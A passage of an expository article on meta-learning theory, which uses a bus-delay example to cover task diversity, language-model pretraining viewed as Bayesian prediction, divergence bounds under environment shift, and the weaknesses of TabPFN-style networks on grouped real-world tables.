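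Li and Yang compare the network with the maximum likelihood estimator, which returns the parameter value that makes the data most probable. For bus routes with normal noise, this estimator is the sample mean, which does worse than the posterior mean with four journeys and almost as well with 100. Their simulations fit this pattern. On small samples, the network beat maximum likelihood at logistic regression and chose between statistical models more accurately than a standard criterion did.

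For large datasets, the difficulty is training the network well enough. The squared error of maximum likelihood shrinks like $1/n$, so the network's squared distance from the posterior mean has to shrink faster for the network to match it. If a generic network takes all $n$ examples as one long input, the number of training tasks it needs may grow exponentially with $n$. Li and Yang prove that for a network that averages information over examples, as classical estimators do, the number of tasks needs to grow only polynomially, or almost linearly for especially smooth models.

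The guarantee for the trained network applies to its average performance over tasks from the simulator, so like any bound on the transfer risk, it does not rule out bad results on unusual tasks.

### The number and variety of training tasks

A simulator can produce a new task for every training step, but researchers sometimes restrict it to a fixed pool to find out how much variety a network needs. Suppose the pool contains only two bus routes, which average 4 and 6 minutes late, with unlimited simulated journeys on each. After seeing four journeys from a route, the best predictor for this pool always predicts a delay between 4 and 6 minutes. On new routes from the original normal environment, its transfer risk is about 4.56, barely above the minimum of 4.50. But on a route that averages 10 minutes late, its expected loss is at least 20. The average loss over ordinary tasks may therefore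 not show that the pool was too narrow.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on pools of linear regression tasks. With a small pool, the network behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the tasks in the pool, and it failed on other tasks. Above a certain pool size, it behaved like ridge regression, which is the best algorithm for the full distribution the pool was drawn from. This is surprising because the predictor limited to the pool always minimises the training objective, so the network did better on new tasks by failing to reach that minimum.

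In *Universal priors* (2026), networks learned to solve estimation problems whose unknown quantities were drawn from one of a few randomly generated priors. In each set of priors used, even the exact Bayesian estimator had a substantial error on some of the priors. The trained transformer stayed very close to this estimator, so it reproduced those errors.

The same paper tests networks on longer datasets than they were trained on. Its experiments suggest that a network remains roughly Bayesian but discounts the evidence, as if the likelihood were raised to a power $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\frac14$, for example, sixteen bus journeys would count as only four, and the network would keep $w=\frac12$ when 0.8 is best. Training on varied dataset sizes helps only up to the largest size included.

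### Where language-model pretraining fits

In ordinary pretraining, a language model predicts each word or piece of a word from the text before it, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. By the same argument as for prior-fitted networks, the ideal result is Bayesian prediction under the distribution of training texts. Some of these texts resemble few-shot tasks. In a bilingual glossary, for example, the first entries show the task, and the model has to predict the later translations.

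Wakayama and Suzuki assume that every prompt has its own randomly drawn task and that its examples are independent given the task, so their order doesn't matter. Most text doesn't fit these assumptions, because the sentences of a document depend on one another and on the order they come in. Nobody can write down the distribution of training texts, so there is no exact Bayesian predictor to compare a real language model with.

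Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that language models train on so much text that the Bayes gap is negligible, leaving only the posterior variance. That would follow if users' prompts came from the same distribution as the training text, but a prompt about a company's private product codes probably doesn't. Also, the $N$ in the $1/N$ term is the number of tasks, and even a very large body of text may contain few instances of a particular kind of task. Developers usually train the model further on instructions and on ratings of its answers, which changes the objective again.

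### When the environment shifts

Environment shift is a difference between the distribution of training tasks, $\rho$, and the distribution of tasks the learner meets later, $\rho'$. When the training tasks are simulated, $\rho$ is the distribution the simulator produces and $\rho'$ is the distribution of tasks in the real environment. Held-out error on simulated tasks is then an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk under $\rho$, rather than the risk under $\rho'$, where the learner will be used.

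Suppose the bus company tunes its algorithm in one city, where routes average 5 minutes late, and uses it in another, where they average 8 minutes late with the same variances. With four journeys per route, the transfer risk of the algorithm with $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$ rises from 4.5 to 6.75. The sample mean has a transfer risk of 5 in both cities, so the company would have done better without meta-learning. With sixteen journeys and $w=0.8$, the gap in the second city is smaller: the tuned algorithm has a transfer risk of 4.56, compared with 4.25 for the sample mean. With four journeys, the tuned algorithm is still better than the sample mean if the two cities' means differ by less than about 1.4 minutes.

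A milder kind of shift changes only the inputs. For this case, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the change in the Bayes gap by a constant times a distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. Their result assumes that the distribution of functions from inputs to outputs stays the same, so it does not apply to the second city.

### What the bounds need to know

Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, bound the expected difference between the transfer risk in the new environment and the average training error on the observed tasks. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the distributions of a whole dataset in the old and new environments. For losses between 0 and 1, and with so many training tasks that no single one has much influence, the shift contributes

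$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')}.$$

More training tasks from the old environment don't reduce this term. If the means of the two cities differ by $\delta$ minutes, the divergence is $\delta^2n/(2(n+4))$. With four journeys, a difference of one minute gives a term of 0.35. A difference of three minutes gives 1.06, which makes the bound useless.

The term also grows with the size of the dataset, because more journeys make the two cities easier to tell apart. With sixteen journeys, a one-minute difference makes the term 0.45. But the harm shrinks as the dataset grows, since the algorithm relies less on $h$. If $w$ is the best weight for the original city in each case, the wrong mean adds 0.25 to the transfer risk with four journeys and 0.04 with sixteen. The divergence measures how different the environments are, which is only loosely related to how much the difference matters to a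 particular algorithm.

The direction of the divergence also matters, because the divergence is infinite if the old environment can produce datasets that are impossible in the new one. This is a serious limitation for simulated tasks, because designers deliberately make simulators broader than the environment they expect. If an algorithm is trained on coins of every kind and then used only on coins that always land heads, the bound is infinite, even though a good algorithm would adapt after a flip or two.

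*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) starts from a similar bound but divides the divergence by the number of examples per task. This isn't valid in general, because examples from the same task aren't independent when tasks differ. Suppose every training coin always lands heads, while half the new coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. The fixed rule "always predict tails" has a training error of 1 and a transfer risk of 0.5 on the new coins, a difference of 0.5. With four flips per coin, Liu's formula limits this difference to 0.29, while the bound of Jose and colleagues allows up to 0.59.

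Liu gives a separate bound, with no divergence term, for moving from a broad environment to a narrow one. Under this bound, adding training tasks that are only weakly related to the new ones helps little and can weaken the guarantee. However, it bounds the difference between two training errors, so it doesn't cover the gap between training error and error on fresh examples.

The main extension is to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Each task is then a world with its own starting conditions, rules for how actions change the situation, and rewards. Liu bounds the divergence between environments by

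$$D_{\text{start}}+(H+1)\max_{s,a}\big(D_{\text{transition}}(s,a)+D_{\text{reward}}(s,a)\big),$$

where $H$ is the horizon and the maximum is over situations $s$ and actions $a$. If a robot moves to a more slippery floor, for example, only the transition term need change, and engineers can concentrate on measuring that. The maximum is pessimistic, because one rarely visited situation can determine it. If rewards are fixed numbers that differ anywhere, the reward term is infinite.

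Computing any of these divergences requires knowledge of the new environment. Without data from it, one can only assume the size of the shift. If a few datasets from it are available, Jose and colleagues propose minimising a weighted average of the training errors in the two environments.

Suppose the bus company has unlimited data from the first city but only five routes with four journeys each from the second, and wants to set $h$ for the second. The first city should get about 62% of the weight if the cities' means differ by half a minute, but only about 4% if they differ by three minutes. The company has to estimate this difference from the five routes, with a standard error of 0.63 minutes, which is small enough to detect a three-minute shift but not a half-minute one.

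### Failures on real tables

*Beyond IID* (2026) compared three pretrained TabPFN-type networks with eight conventional methods on 142 real datasets. The pretrained networks did best on small tables split randomly into training and test rows. They did worse than conventional neural networks and tree-based methods on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

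The definition of transfer risk assumes that the test example comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Grouped data violate this assumption when the test example comes from a new group, such as a new hospital. A simulator that follows the definition therefore never trains a network for that case.

The pretrained networks also lost on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, but that result is harder to interpret because two of the three didn't run on those tables. The benchmark gave them the scores of a default random forest instead.

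For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the simulator to generate tables in which the test rows come from a different group. On the same benchmark, the new network ranked first overall. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best conventional methods on grouped data and on data where the test rows come later in time. When larger tables were included, tuned conventional networks still led on both kinds of data. The simulator probably contributed to the improvement, but the new network is also much larger and encodes table values differently, and on some grouped datasets the researchers gave it the group labels as an input.

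*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) shows that the better method for medical records can depend on the dataset. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset, ahead of 0.828 for the tree-based method XGBoost. On two collections of intensive-care records, it scored 0.792 and 0.759, while XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792. TabPFN-3 could have lost because the simulator was wrong or because the network approximated the simulator's Bayesian predictions badly. Testing both methods on simulated tables of the same size would help to distinguish these causes. If TabPFN-3 won there and lost only on the real records, the simulator would be the more likely cause.
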